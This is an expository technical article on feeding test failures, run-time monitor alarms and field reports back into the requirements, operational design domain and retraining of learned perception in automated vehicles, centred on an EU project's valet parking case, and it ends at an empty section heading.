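# Feeding test and monitor findings back into the requirements and retraining of safety-critical learned perception

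## How findings return to the design of a learned perception module

A perception module is the part of an automated vehicle that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, usually a list of detected objects, each with a type, position and speed. The planning and braking software works from that list, so it cannot react to a pedestrian who is missing from it. In current designs the module is mostly a learned component, so its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers collect camera images, people mark the cars and pedestrians in them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights of a neural network (often many millions of numbers) until its output agrees with the marks.

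No collection of images covers everything a car will encounter, so developers expect to revise the module after its first release. They work in a continuous engineering loop, in which they use findings from testing and operation to change the requirements, data or design, then test and release the changed system again. A finding is a recorded test failure, monitor alarm or field report that may call for a change. Many findings come from monitoring tools. A design-time monitor checks requirements, components or simulated runs before release and reports faults. A run-time monitor checks the system in operation, reports suspected faults and may trigger a safe action such as braking.

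Only some findings call for a design change. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible responses to what run-time monitors report. The system can ignore a misclassified object that makes no difference to the driving decision. It can protect itself, for instance by switching to a simpler controller. Or the developers can improve the design, for instance by adding the new situation to the training data.

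### Why the requirements and the data stay incomplete

For conventional safety-critical software, engineers write a specification of what the program must do and test the program against it. Nobody has managed to write such a specification for recognising a pedestrian in an array of pixels, so developers supply examples instead. Bensalem and colleagues cite the slogan for this practice, "data is the new specification". Whatever the examples leave out is unspecified, and no tool reports the gap the way a compiler reports a missing definition. A car can then cause harm although nothing in it has broken. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers such hazards, which arise from performance limits and incomplete specifications.

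*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives an example of an omission in a specification that carries over into the training data. The designers of an automated vehicle specify its behaviour but leave out occluded areas, the places behind parked cars or walls from which a pedestrian can emerge. Part of the remedy is to add occlusion to the specification, along with the behaviour expected near it. If the vehicle uses learned models for perception and decision-making, the remedy also includes a dataset requirement, in the sense of ISO/PAS 8800 (a document on AI safety in road vehicles), that the training data contain labelled occluded areas.

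Collecting more data helps less than one might hope because difficult situations are so rare. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at the robotaxi company Waymo for unusual and difficult scenes, known as the long tail. Their automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted some 30% of those, leaving around 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. One category in the search covers objects on the road, such as animals and furniture. The figure depends on knowing what to look for, since the search relied on labels generated by detection and tracking software and could presumably miss objects that the software overlooked.

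Developers can also simplify the problem by limiting where the system has to work, for example to a car park instead of a city. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as place, speed and weather, in which the system is meant to work. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from the definition in the industry standard SAE J3016, which also covers time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. But people write the ODD too, and they can set its limits wrongly.

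Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 specialists, 13 from automotive companies and three from research institutes, most of them in Sweden. The interviewees described sensors, models and regulations changing faster than the requirements documents, until the written requirements no longer match what the system has learned to do. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they suggest that an engineer who picks up a finding may be comparing it with an outdated document.

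### Why retraining is unlike fixing a line of code

In ordinary code, a reviewer can usually trace which parts of the program depend on a corrected condition. Retraining a neural network is harder to review because there is no separate condition to correct, and the same weights contribute to the output for very different images. Let θ be the weights, L the error on the image that failed, and η a small step size. One training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L. If f(x) is the score that the network gives to "pedestrian" on another image x, the step changes that score by approximately −η ∇f(x)·∇L, where both gradients are with respect to θ. To this approximation, the change is zero only when the two gradients are at right angles, and the training step does not ensure this for pedestrians whom the old model already found. Including old images in the training counteracts the change on those images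 but does not guarantee the same for images outside the set.

A regression is an input that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard regressions are to avoid. It describes work at Fujitsu on a network that sorted 10,186 images of cars into seven classes. To limit side effects, the team adjusted only the few weights that seemed to matter for the failures and not for the successes, instead of retraining the network. They tried 66 settings, with ten runs each. For partly hidden cars, overall accuracy held up, but some images still regressed. For a group of images defined by front and rear views, they found settings with no regressions on the test data, but the gain in accuracy was small. When they required no regressions in both the training and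 the test data, the number of repaired images fell to about zero or one.

Unlike the classifier just described, which gives one answer per image, a detector must find every object in a scene, and this creates an additional problem in retraining. De Monte, Dalle Pezze and Susto (2025), in *Teach YOLO to Remember*, study a widely used family of detectors that learn new kinds of object in stages. Such networks tend to forget the old kinds as they learn the new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Incomplete labels make it worse. If a team photographs cows in a car park and labels only the cows, any pedestrian in those pictures counts as background, and training pushes the detector towards ignoring pedestrians.

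Retraining does not always cause forgetting, however. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025), a detector from the same family learned six classes of fruit and kept its score of about 36.7% on COCO, a standard benchmark with 80 everyday categories. One possible explanation in the paper is that the fruit training changed weights, or combinations of weights, that mattered little for the older task, which fits the arithmetic above. Still, a benchmark average can stay level while individual detections get better or worse, and a pedestrian's safety depends on individual detections. A team that retrains a detector has to measure what happened to the old behaviour, because it cannot infer this from the size or purpose of the change.

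### The valet parking system

The most complete worked example of such a loop in the open literature on parking comes from FOCETA (Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy), a European Union research project that ran from 2020 to 2023. *Continuous engineering for a new generation of intelligent technologies*, a notice from fortiss, a Munich research institute that took part, lists partners including universities in Grenoble, Liverpool, Graz and Thessaloniki and the companies DENSO, Intel and Siemens. One stated aim was to verify systems incrementally and so avoid repeating the whole effort, according to the EU's project description on CORDIS, *Continuous engineering for new-era, complex smart robotics*.

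In *Continuous Engineering for Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Bensalem, Katsaros and colleagues describe the methodology as alternating between a phase of design and virtual testing and a phase of deployment and operation. The cycle includes one design flow for building a learned component and another for integrating it with conventionally engineered parts. The whole cycle uses formal specifications, which are requirements written in a logical notation that software can check. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, these specifications make requirements precise at the start, provide the pass criteria for tests during development, and define what monitors check in operation. The partners tried the approach on a controller for anaesthetic infusion as well as on parking.

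DENSO, a supplier of car parts, built the parking case. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone, and the system drives it to a free bay and later brings it back. Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, arrange the development platform in three layers:

- Requirements management holds the ODD, the safety concept, the requirements and a database of scenarios. (DENSO's name for this layer is "V&V management", for verification and validation.)
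- Test management turns the scenarios into test cases, searches for the critical ones, and runs the design-time monitors.
- The testing platform contains the simulated car and car park together with the run-time monitors.

In the simulated car, a learned detector converts camera images into a list of objects, and an emergency braking function uses the list to adjust speed. In the main test scenario, two pedestrians step out from between parked cars. The nearer one hides the other, who then walks into the car's path.

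The safety goal is that, within the ODD, the car does not collide with pedestrians while it is moving. Parking is a tractable first case largely because a stationary car counts as safe. This goal requires the detector to identify pedestrians within a set safety distance of the car, with the correct position (up to a stated error), a sufficiently large outline, and the correct velocity. Esen and Liao leave the distance and the permitted error as symbols.

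The ODD requires lanes to be at least 3 metres wide for one-way traffic and 5 metres otherwise, and free of snow and ice. It limits the car's velocity to between −1 and 2.8 m/s (at most about 10 km/h) and its acceleration to between −7 and 2 m/s². If the detector reports a pedestrian within the safety distance and the time to collision is below a set threshold, the brakes must deliver a deceleration of at least 7 m/s². From 2.8 m/s, that stops the car in 0.4 seconds and 0.56 metres (2.8² divided by twice 7). Each half second of sensing and computing before braking adds 1.4 metres. The brakes are hardly the weak point at these speeds, and most of the safety case depends on the detector identifying the pedestrian in time.

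### Three routes back into the design

The route that gets the most attention is retraining the detector on the kinds of objects it missed. When Esen and Liao placed unknown objects such as animals in the simulated car park, the detector usually failed to recognise them because the training data had contained none. A run-time monitor, which compares the detector's output with independent estimates of depth and motion, raised the risk level and signalled a safety component that stops the car. Developers can also use the alarm as a finding about the detector. They can then collect images with animals in them, retrain the detector and test the new version.

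Another route stays within the top layer. Requirements-analysis software checks for missing or contradictory requirements, and engineers correct the text without any driving or retraining. The limits quoted above may contain one such contradiction. The ODD keeps acceleration no lower than −7 m/s², while the braking requirement sets a minimum deceleration of 7 m/s². Only a deceleration of exactly 7 m/s² satisfies both, so a brake that does better than required takes the car outside its ODD. The conflict is probably harmless here, and any engineer would understand the intent, but an automatic test would apply both limits as written.

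The remaining route starts from simulation traces, which are time-stamped records of the positions and speeds of the car and the road users around it. Specification mining, which infers rules from recorded behaviour, turns these traces into proposed changes to the requirements and the operational design domain (ODD). After repeated failures in poor light, for example, engineers might tighten the lighting limit without changing the detector.

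DENSO demonstrated a platform in which the tools worked together and the monitor reacted to animals that the detector had missed. The last step, retraining the detector on animals, remained a proposal. Esen and Liao write that it "would allow" the next generation of the product to detect animals. They report no retrained detector, no detection rate for animals, and no check on whether such a detector still finds pedestrians as well as before. Their detector results concern a different change, a training objective that puts more weight on safety.

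Later work on the same parking system, *FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), strengthened the protection with a newer monitor. When the researchers put a cow that the detector had never seen into the simulated car park, the monitor slowed the car before it hit the animal. The car avoided more than 80% of collisions across their simulations of unusual situations. They had not yet used the monitor's output to improve the detector, but planned to. These tests were all simulated, and DENSO had trained the detector on synthetic images. Bensalem and colleagues caution in their paper on provable guarantees that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily realistic, so a repair that works on simulated cows would need a further test on real ones.

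### What to change, how to check it, who approves it

The animal exposes a gap in the requirements as well as in the training data. The safety goal and the published detection requirement both concern pedestrians, so a detector that misses a cow violates neither. If the team only retrained the detector, testers would still have no pass criterion, because nobody has specified how small an animal it must find, at what distance or how reliably. The team could write that requirement and then gather data to meet it. It could also restrict the ODD to enclosed garages, where animals are unlikely, or decide that a monitor that stops the car is sufficient. These options differ greatly in cost, and the alarm alone is not enough to choose between them.

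Whatever repair the team chooses, it has to show that the repair worked and left the rest of the module's behaviour intact. This evidence has to come from selected tests and from earlier evidence that still applies, because driving the new version for long enough is unrealistic. Esen and Liao cite an estimate that a highly automated vehicle would need at least 6.62 billion test kilometres to demonstrate safe operation, and on a strict reading the count would restart after every retraining.

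That evidence normally goes into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, built parts of one for the valet parking system. They point out that changing the detector means recreating the case, which takes considerable time and money, and that changing the requirements makes the existing case obsolete. Re-certification means re-establishing, for the changed system, the approval or safety claim that its earlier version held. A research simulation doesn't need anyone's approval. For a car on sale, approval might have to come from the maker's own safety team, an independent assessor or a public authority, depending on the change and the country. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *The DevSafeOps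 Dilemma*, reviewed the literature on rapid development and operation of automated driving and found several unsolved problems in making continuous updates safe. Saeeda and Abraham report that in the companies they studied, software updates outpace re-certification and a backlog of unvalidated changes builds up.

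## Collecting findings and diagnosing their cause

A development team has to collect failures and work out their causes before choosing a repair. It needs several sources of findings because each one misses some kinds of failure.

### Searching for failures before release

Most simulated drives end without incident, so running them at random finds the dangerous ones slowly. Search-based testing runs a simulated scenario, scores how close it came to an accident, and uses the score to choose the settings for later runs. *OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and Safin, 2023) describes an open-source framework for this kind of testing. Engineers at DENSO used the framework to test the emergency brake of the valet parking system.

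In one demonstration, a pedestrian crosses in front of a car with automatic emergency braking. The search varies three numbers: the car's speed (1 to 22 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 3 m/s), and the distance between them when the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 60 metres). After each run, the program calculates two fitness scores, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian and the car's speed at that moment. The search looks for runs with a small distance and a high speed. The speed matters because a car that stops 20 centimetres short of a pedestrian has braked successfully, while a car that passes at the same distance at 8 m/s has had a near miss. A run counts as a failure only if the distance is zero and the car is still moving.

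With two scores, there is often no single worst run. Suppose the car comes within 0.5 metres at 2 m/s in run A, within 1.5 metres at 6 m/s in run B, and within 2 metres at 1 m/s in run C. The search algorithm in the demonstration, NSGA-II, ranks A and B above C because each is more dangerous on both scores, but it does not rank A against B. It then combines and slightly alters the settings of the higher-ranked runs to produce the next batch. Over many batches, the runs move towards collisions.

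The search cannot find a failure that depends on something the scenario has no setting for. For example, varying these three numbers cannot reveal a failure to detect a cow. The proportion of failures in a search also does not indicate how often the car would fail on the road, because the algorithm is designed to concentrate on dangerous settings.

In fault injection, testers damage part of the system on purpose and observe the effect. For example, they might flip one bit in a stored weight to imitate a memory fault. Esen and Liao list PyTorchALFI, a tool for injecting faults into neural networks, among the parking platform's design-time monitors. Testers can also corrupt the input. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* with a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The detector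 made errors on 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images, on 29% with heavy fog added, and on 82% with heavy noise added. Like scenario search, these tests cover only the problems somebody thought of.

### What run-time monitors compare

In operation, nobody labels images as they arrive, so the system's predictions can't be checked against correct answers right away. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes the usual substitute of watching for changes in the distribution of inputs or predictions. Perception also has more direct methods. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) sorts them into monitors that learn from past successes and failures, monitors that look for inconsistencies, and monitors that estimate the network's uncertainty.

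FuzzOD, the parking-system monitor that reacted to animals, is a consistency monitor. It compares the detector's list of objects with estimates of depth and motion from a second neural network. Because these estimates are also imprecise, FuzzOD converts their agreement with the list into a risk level using fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of yes or no.

The newer FuzzRisk makes the comparison more explicit. Liao and colleagues extract the objects that matter for safety from a depth map and compare them with the detector's boxes by position in the image and distance from the car. If the depth map shows something solid a few metres ahead, such as a cow, and the detector has put no box there, the risk level rises. They found that this disagreement correlates strongly with the detector's true error. Esen and Liao give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for FuzzOD. If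 a monitor takes its depth estimates from the same camera as the detector, glare or a dirty lens may mislead both at once.

Other monitors check rules written in temporal logic, a notation for describing how things change over time. For example, a rule might require the car always to stay at least 2 metres from every detected pedestrian. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, explain that such monitors often calculate a robustness score, which measures how far the behaviour satisfies or violates the rule. If the measured distances are 3.1, 2.4 and 1.9 metres, the margins are 1.1, 0.4 and −0.1 metres. The score for an "always" rule is the smallest margin, in this case −0.1, which means the car broke the rule by 10 centimetres.

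These rules are precise and engineers can read them, but they depend on the perception module's output. DejaVu, one of the monitors in the parking project, processes a list of events. In an example from *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, each event records a detected object and its distance, and the rule compares each distance with a limit. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no event for that pedestrian, so the rule holds and the monitor raises no alarm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that rules about what a camera shows usually need extra learned modules, which can also fail. Their alternative compares the current image with reference images using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network calculates for each image. They tested it on robot navigation and manipulation tasks, so its value for cars is still unknown.

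### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. Dario and colleagues built a simple one that measures each image's brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four falls in a range that was very rare in training.

Such a rejection is not reliable evidence of error, because a detector can correctly find a pedestrian in fog that it never met in training and can miss an ordinary pedestrian in daylight. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor would raise an alarm for every input outside this set and for no others. The definition refers to the particular model but not to its training data,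 so retraining is likely to change the scope, and a monitor that suited the old detector may not suit the new one.

The runway experiment shows that the detector can often be right on images the monitor treats as unusual. In the heaviest fog, the detector was right on 71% of the images, but the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 95% of all the images, including nearly all of those the detector had handled correctly. Unusual images and detector errors mostly coincided under the heaviest noise, where the detector failed on 82% of the images and the monitor rejected every one of them.

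Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether several monitors could tell when a detector had missed a person. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 50%. On ordinary photographs, three out-of-distribution methods did little better than guessing, scoring between 52.5% and 54.3%, while a monitor trained on examples of the detector's own failures scored 92.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as the researchers acknowledge, because the out-of-distribution methods learned only from successes. Still, it suggests that a team that has labelled its past failures should train a monitor on them. On unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as cartoons and sketches, the failure-trained monitor's average fell to 80.3%, while the best out-of-distribution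 method rose to 68.9%.

Some out-of-distribution detectors may not measure unfamiliarity well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that one popular group of methods measures uncertainty instead, and another measures distance between the network's internal features. European aviation guidance names the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation as separate targets for monitoring, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). That paper proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that normally support it are absent, even if the image looks normal and the network is confident.

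### How many errors the monitors catch

Several recent experiments measured both the errors monitors catch and the false alarms they raise. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a detector that uses lidar (laser distance measurements) on 6,019 frames of real driving from nuScenes, a public dataset. Their monitor calculates simple statistics of the detector's internal activity over four successive frames. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user within 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side, which happened in 918 frames.

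Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used the same dataset to monitor four systems that convert sensor data directly into a planned path. They defined an error as a plan that would bring the car within 1 metre of another road user, and they counted whole episodes instead of frames because one dangerous situation lasts for several frames. The table shows their results beside those of the runway experiment, in which Dario and colleagues combined three monitors: the out-of-distribution detector, a check that the aircraft was inside the ODD, and a check on the network's internal features.

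| Experiment | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector (Yatbaz and colleagues) | 80% of frames with a missed road user | 50% of frames without one |
| Same monitor, more sensitive setting | 95% | 76% |
| Runway detector, three monitors (Dario and colleagues) | 48% of images with an error | 39% of images without one |
| Path planners (Xiong and colleagues) | 34–54% of dangerous episodes | one every two minutes |
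| Same monitor, more sensitive setting | 71–84% | one every 30 seconds |

Letting any of these monitors stop a car by itself would make the car useless. Yatbaz and colleagues describe theirs as a supplementary signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. Xiong and colleagues add that a false-alarm rate fit for a product, perhaps one per hour, can't be measured on this dataset because its test portion lasts only 50 minutes.

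The monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on past failures did better at a stricter setting, where it rejected 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. Among the images it accepted, the detector had found 84.5% of the people, compared with 64.3% among all images. In bad-weather images, which matter more for driving, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor also has to run a second large network alongside the detector, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay.

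### Rare errors and frequent alarms

Errors were common in these experiments. Yatbaz and colleagues had them in 15% of their test frames. A detector fit for the road would make critical errors far less often, and as errors become rarer, a smaller share of alarms are real. Suppose a detector makes one critical error per 10,000 frames, and a monitor catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other frames, which would be much better than anything in the table. In a million frames, the monitor would catch 80 of the 100 critical errors and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 126 would be real.

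In general, if errors occur in a proportion p of frames, and the monitor catches a proportion r of them and raises false alarms on a proportion f of the other frames, the proportion of alarms that are real is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.008%, or one in 12,500 frames, for half of the alarms to be real.

A similar effect probably explains part of a difference in Xiong and colleagues' results. With the monitor's threshold set to catch half of one planner's unsafe plans, 63% of the alarms were real on ordinary driving data, where about 8% of plans were unsafe. In a simulator that stages dangerous situations, where about 50% of plans were unsafe, 95% of the alarms were real. They retrained the monitor for the simulator, so the base rate is not the only difference. A supplier's figure for the reliability of alarms is of little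 use without the frequency of errors in the test.

At ten frames per second, a million frames take less than 28 hours to record, and the example monitor would raise an alarm about every ten seconds. Reviewing every alarm for 30 seconds would take 84 hours. Merging consecutive alarms from one situation shortens the list considerably, and a second, slower check can then filter what remains. If this check kept 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, 72 real and about 500 false alarms would be left, so about one in eight would be real. This assumes that the second check's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. If shadows confuse both, the filter will remove fewer false alarms.

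Filtering doesn't help find the 20 errors for which the monitor raised no alarm. To find those, the team has to examine a sample of the frames without alarms. Only about one in 50,000 of these frames contains an error, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Even then, at 95% confidence, there could be up to about 300 undetected errors in the million frames. Reviewers can improve their chances by sampling more heavily where an error would matter, for example among frames with something close in front of the car. They then need to record each frame's probability of selection so they can correct for it when estimating overall error rates.

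### Fleet review, shadow running and outsiders

Some checks are easier on recordings than in a moving car, because the reviewer can use what happened next. Rahman and colleagues describe a method that tracks each detected object over time and between two cameras. If the detector reports a pedestrian in one second, not in the next, and then again, it has probably missed someone. A company can run this check on recordings from its whole fleet, but the check won't find a pedestrian whom the detector missed throughout.

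In shadow running, a new model receives the same sensor data as the model in control but has no influence on the car. Engineers collect the cases in which the two disagree, or in which a human driver braked and the software would not have. This exposes the new model to real traffic at little risk. But engineers cannot tell from a disagreement alone which model is right, and models trained on the same data are likely to share some mistakes. Shadow running also cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the new model's driving.

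People outside the company can notice failures that produce no alarm and no disagreement, as when a school district in Texas reported robotaxis driving past stopped school buses. They can report a failure without a theory of what might go wrong inside the software. But their reports arrive late, tend to cover conspicuous events, and rarely include the exact time and place engineers need to find the recording.

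A report or an alarm is of little use unless the car saved the right information at the time. At a minimum, a finding needs:

- the raw sensor data, from some seconds before the event until some seconds after it, so that engineers can run the same or a newer model on it;
- the versions of the detector and the monitor, because both may have changed by the time somebody investigates;
- the monitor's score, including scores below the alarm threshold, so that the team can work out what a different threshold would have caught;
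- the action taken by the car or a person, because a car that braked on an alarm may have prevented the collision that would have shown the alarm to be real.

### Diagnosing a finding

Diagnosis starts with checks that can rule out a finding with little effort and ends with the search for a cause, which may occupy several teams. Suppose the parking system's monitor reports something solid 6 metres ahead where the detector's list is empty.

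To check whether they can reproduce the failure, engineers run the same version of the detector on the saved sensor data. If the detector now finds the object it missed, they should suspect a dropped image, a delay or a hardware fault, which retraining would not fix.

A failure found in simulation needs a different check, because the simulator may have caused it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents MultiSim, an extension of OpenSBT that runs each test in several simulators and combines the results. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) cites one study that found notable differences between two simulators testing the same driver-assistance component, and another that found major gaps between simulated and physical tests. If two simulators give different results, the team does not know which is right and may need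 to test on a real track.

The label needs checking, because the person who marks what was in the recording can make mistakes. The definition of an error also needs checking. Testers usually compare a detector's box with the true box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Dario and colleagues required a result of at least 0.7, whereas 0.5 is more common, so a box that scores 0.6 is an error under their rule but correct under the more common one. In the lidar experiment, a frame counted as an error if the nearest matching detection was more than 3 metres from the true position. A pedestrian detected in the wrong place and one missed completely therefore counted as the same kind of error, though the two failures may need different repairs.

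The team should check whether the situation was inside the ODD, though this can be hard to determine. When Dario and colleagues compared a public set of 12,212 runway images with an ODD for landing, only 64% fell inside it. They could check only the aircraft's position and angle, because the dataset had no information on weather. If the car was outside its ODD, the detector may have done nothing wrong, and the team should ask why the system was still driving.

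Diagnosing a finding includes deciding whether the detector broke a stated requirement or a requirement was missing. If the solid object was an animal, which the parking system's requirements leave out, the finding goes first to the people who write the requirements. If it was a pedestrian, the answer may still be unclear, because nobody can say whether a miss at 6 metres breaks the requirement until someone sets a numerical safety distance.

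A perception error may not matter to the whole system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes a misperception, such as a missed object, from a hazardous misperception, which leads to a collision. Ideally, a monitor would intervene only for the hazardous kind. Missing a pedestrian who is walking away behind the car, for example, has no consequences. But one harmless outcome is weak evidence that an error doesn't matter, since the same miss half a second later might have caused an injury. The team can recreate the scene in simulation and vary the speeds and distances around the recorded values, as OpenSBT does, to find out whether the miss ever leads to a collision.

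Simulation can also help engineers find the cause of a failure, because the simulator records the true position of every object. Engineers can replace the detector's list of objects with the true one and run the scene again. If the car now stops, the fault lies in perception. If it still hits the pedestrian, the planner or the brakes are at fault, possibly along with the detector. The detector is often not the cause. Xiong and colleagues found that only 11% to 21% of unsafe plans involved an object that the system had failed to detect. In the rest, the system had detected the other road user but still planned a path too close to it.

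If the fault is in perception, the team checks the sensor next, since a dirty lens or poor calibration should affect other recordings from the same car. The team then has to determine whether the cause is a gap in the data or a fault in the model. Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's total error into three parts. Estimation error is the difference between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture, and better training can reduce it. Approximation error is the difference between that best network and the best possible classifier, and reducing it takes a different architecture. The remainder is Bayes error, which arises, for instance, when two people would label the same image differently. Only better data collection and preparation can reduce it.

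Nobody can calculate these parts for a real detector, because the best possible network is unknown. The first part also combines missing data with poor training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates them, and gives the example of a model that fails to learn one traffic sign because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. A practical test is to look in the training data for cases similar to the failure. If there are hardly any, missing data is the likely cause. If there are plenty and the detector fails on those too, adding more will probably not help, and the team should examine the training procedure, the labels or the architecture.

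The two remaining possible causes, the monitor and the human operator, are outside the driving software. The monitor may have raised a false alarm, in which case the finding is about the monitor. If the detector failed and the monitor raised no alarm, there are two findings, one about each. The operator may also have contributed, for example by dismissing a correct alarm or sending the car outside its ODD.

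### Grouping failures

Teams can learn little about what to change from a single missed pedestrian, so they look for failures with something in common. They first merge frames from the same event, because otherwise one long event looks like a pattern. OpenSBT uses a decision tree to group its failures. The algorithm tries thresholds on each setting, keeps the one that best separates failures from passes, and repeats this within each part. The result is a readable condition that teams could use to revise the ODD or look for the fault.

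In the demonstration with the crossing pedestrian, the tree produced the condition "car speed below 8.33 m/s (30 km/h)". One would expect faster cars to be more dangerous, so this result needs an explanation before anyone acts on it. The brake may have a weakness at low speed, or the scenario may be responsible, because a fast car that starts at most 60 metres away has often passed before the pedestrian reaches its lane. New tests on both sides of the threshold, with the pedestrian's start adjusted to the car's speed, could distinguish between these explanations.

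For failures on the road, a team also needs to know how common each condition is in ordinary driving. Suppose 9 of 12 missed pedestrians were missed at dusk. If three quarters of all encounters with pedestrians happened at dusk, that share is what we would expect by chance. If only a tenth did, the detector missed pedestrians 27 times as often at dusk as at other times. The comparison requires records of uneventful driving, which is another reason to keep a sample of frames with no alarm. With only 12 failures and dozens of recorded conditions, some condition will look important by chance, so the team should confirm the pattern on new recordings. A confirmed group can become a slice, a defined part of the test data that the team scores separately from then on.

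### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If a dirty lens caused the missed detections, retraining the detector leaves the lens dirty. The team must also pay for new data, training and a full round of tests, and it risks regressions. If the team dismisses a real failure as a false alarm and raises the monitor's threshold to prevent more alarms, it makes the system less safe. A wrong label does more lasting damage because it enters the training data and trains the detector to repeat the mistake.

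Small error rates in diagnosis add up when most alarms are false. In the example with 10,080 alarms, suppose that reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of the real alarms and wrongly accept 1% of the false ones. They would pass on 72 real errors and about 100 false ones, so more than half of the cases that reach the retraining team would be ones that the detector had handled correctly.

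## Revising requirements and the conditions of use

If the detector met its written requirements and the car was still in danger, the specification was at fault. The team can then add a missing requirement, resolve a contradiction, tighten a threshold or narrow the operational design domain.

Adding a requirement makes sense when the system will keep meeting the situation and has to cope with it. If deer regularly wander into an open-air car park, for example, the detector needs a requirement that covers animals. This change usually takes the most work, because the team needs training data and tests for the new requirement.

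Resolving a contradiction takes little work, but engineers first have to learn why each limit exists. In the valet parking system, the ODD's cap of 7 m/s² on deceleration conflicts with the braking requirement. If the cap was meant only for ordinary driving, the team can exempt emergency stops from it. If it reflects what the tyres can do, the braking requirement has no margin, and the team should lower it and accept a longer stopping distance.

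Tightening a test threshold is appropriate when a near miss occurs even though every component passed its tests. For example, if a car stopped 10 centimetres from a pedestrian and the test required only that it not touch anyone, engineers could require a gap of half a metre instead. The car would then brake earlier, but also more often for people who were never going to step in front of it.

Narrowing the ODD is the fastest option and needs no new data, but it reduces the service and works only if something keeps the car out of the excluded conditions. An operator can easily enforce "enclosed garages only" because it knows which sites it serves. "No strong glare" is much harder to enforce if the car has to detect glare with the same camera that the glare is blinding.

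### Finding gaps in the written requirements

Software can find some gaps before a failure exposes them. The parking project used a tool called RFT, which is based on the method in *Semantic Modeling and Analysis of Natural Language System Requirements* (Mokos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2022). The method restricts the wording of requirements to terms from an ontology, a structured vocabulary that defines each term and its relation to the others.

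An engineer writes a requirement by filling the slots in a sentence pattern, such as "the [system] shall [action] the [item] within [quantity]". Each slot points to an entry in the ontology, so a program can query the whole set of requirements much like a database. The queries look for:

- slots that nobody has filled with a concrete value;
- inputs that one function needs and no other requirement provides;
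- states that no requirement mentions, although other states of the same system appear;
- pairs of requirements that give the same subject conflicting actions or quantities.

Checking the parking system's six published requirements by hand in this way reveals another gap besides the missing number for the safety distance. The emergency brake depends on the time to collision, but none of the six assigns a component to calculate it. DENSO may have covered this elsewhere, since the six are only a selection. The conflict over 7 m/s² is harder for software to detect because one limit applies to the vehicle's acceleration and the other to the brake's deceleration. The ontology would have to define these as the same quantity with opposite signs.

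The same dependence limits what the tool can do about animals. A query can show that no detection requirement covers them only if the ontology's builders thought to list animals among the things that may appear in a car park. Mokos and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is only as effective as the ontologies available for the domain. They tried it on a modest case from space systems, which is weak evidence that it works for road vehicles. A team that learns about animals from a monitor alarm should therefore add them to the ontology as well as to the detector's requirement. The query can then find other requirements, such as those for braking and path planning, that mention only pedestrians.

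### Mining rules from simulation traces

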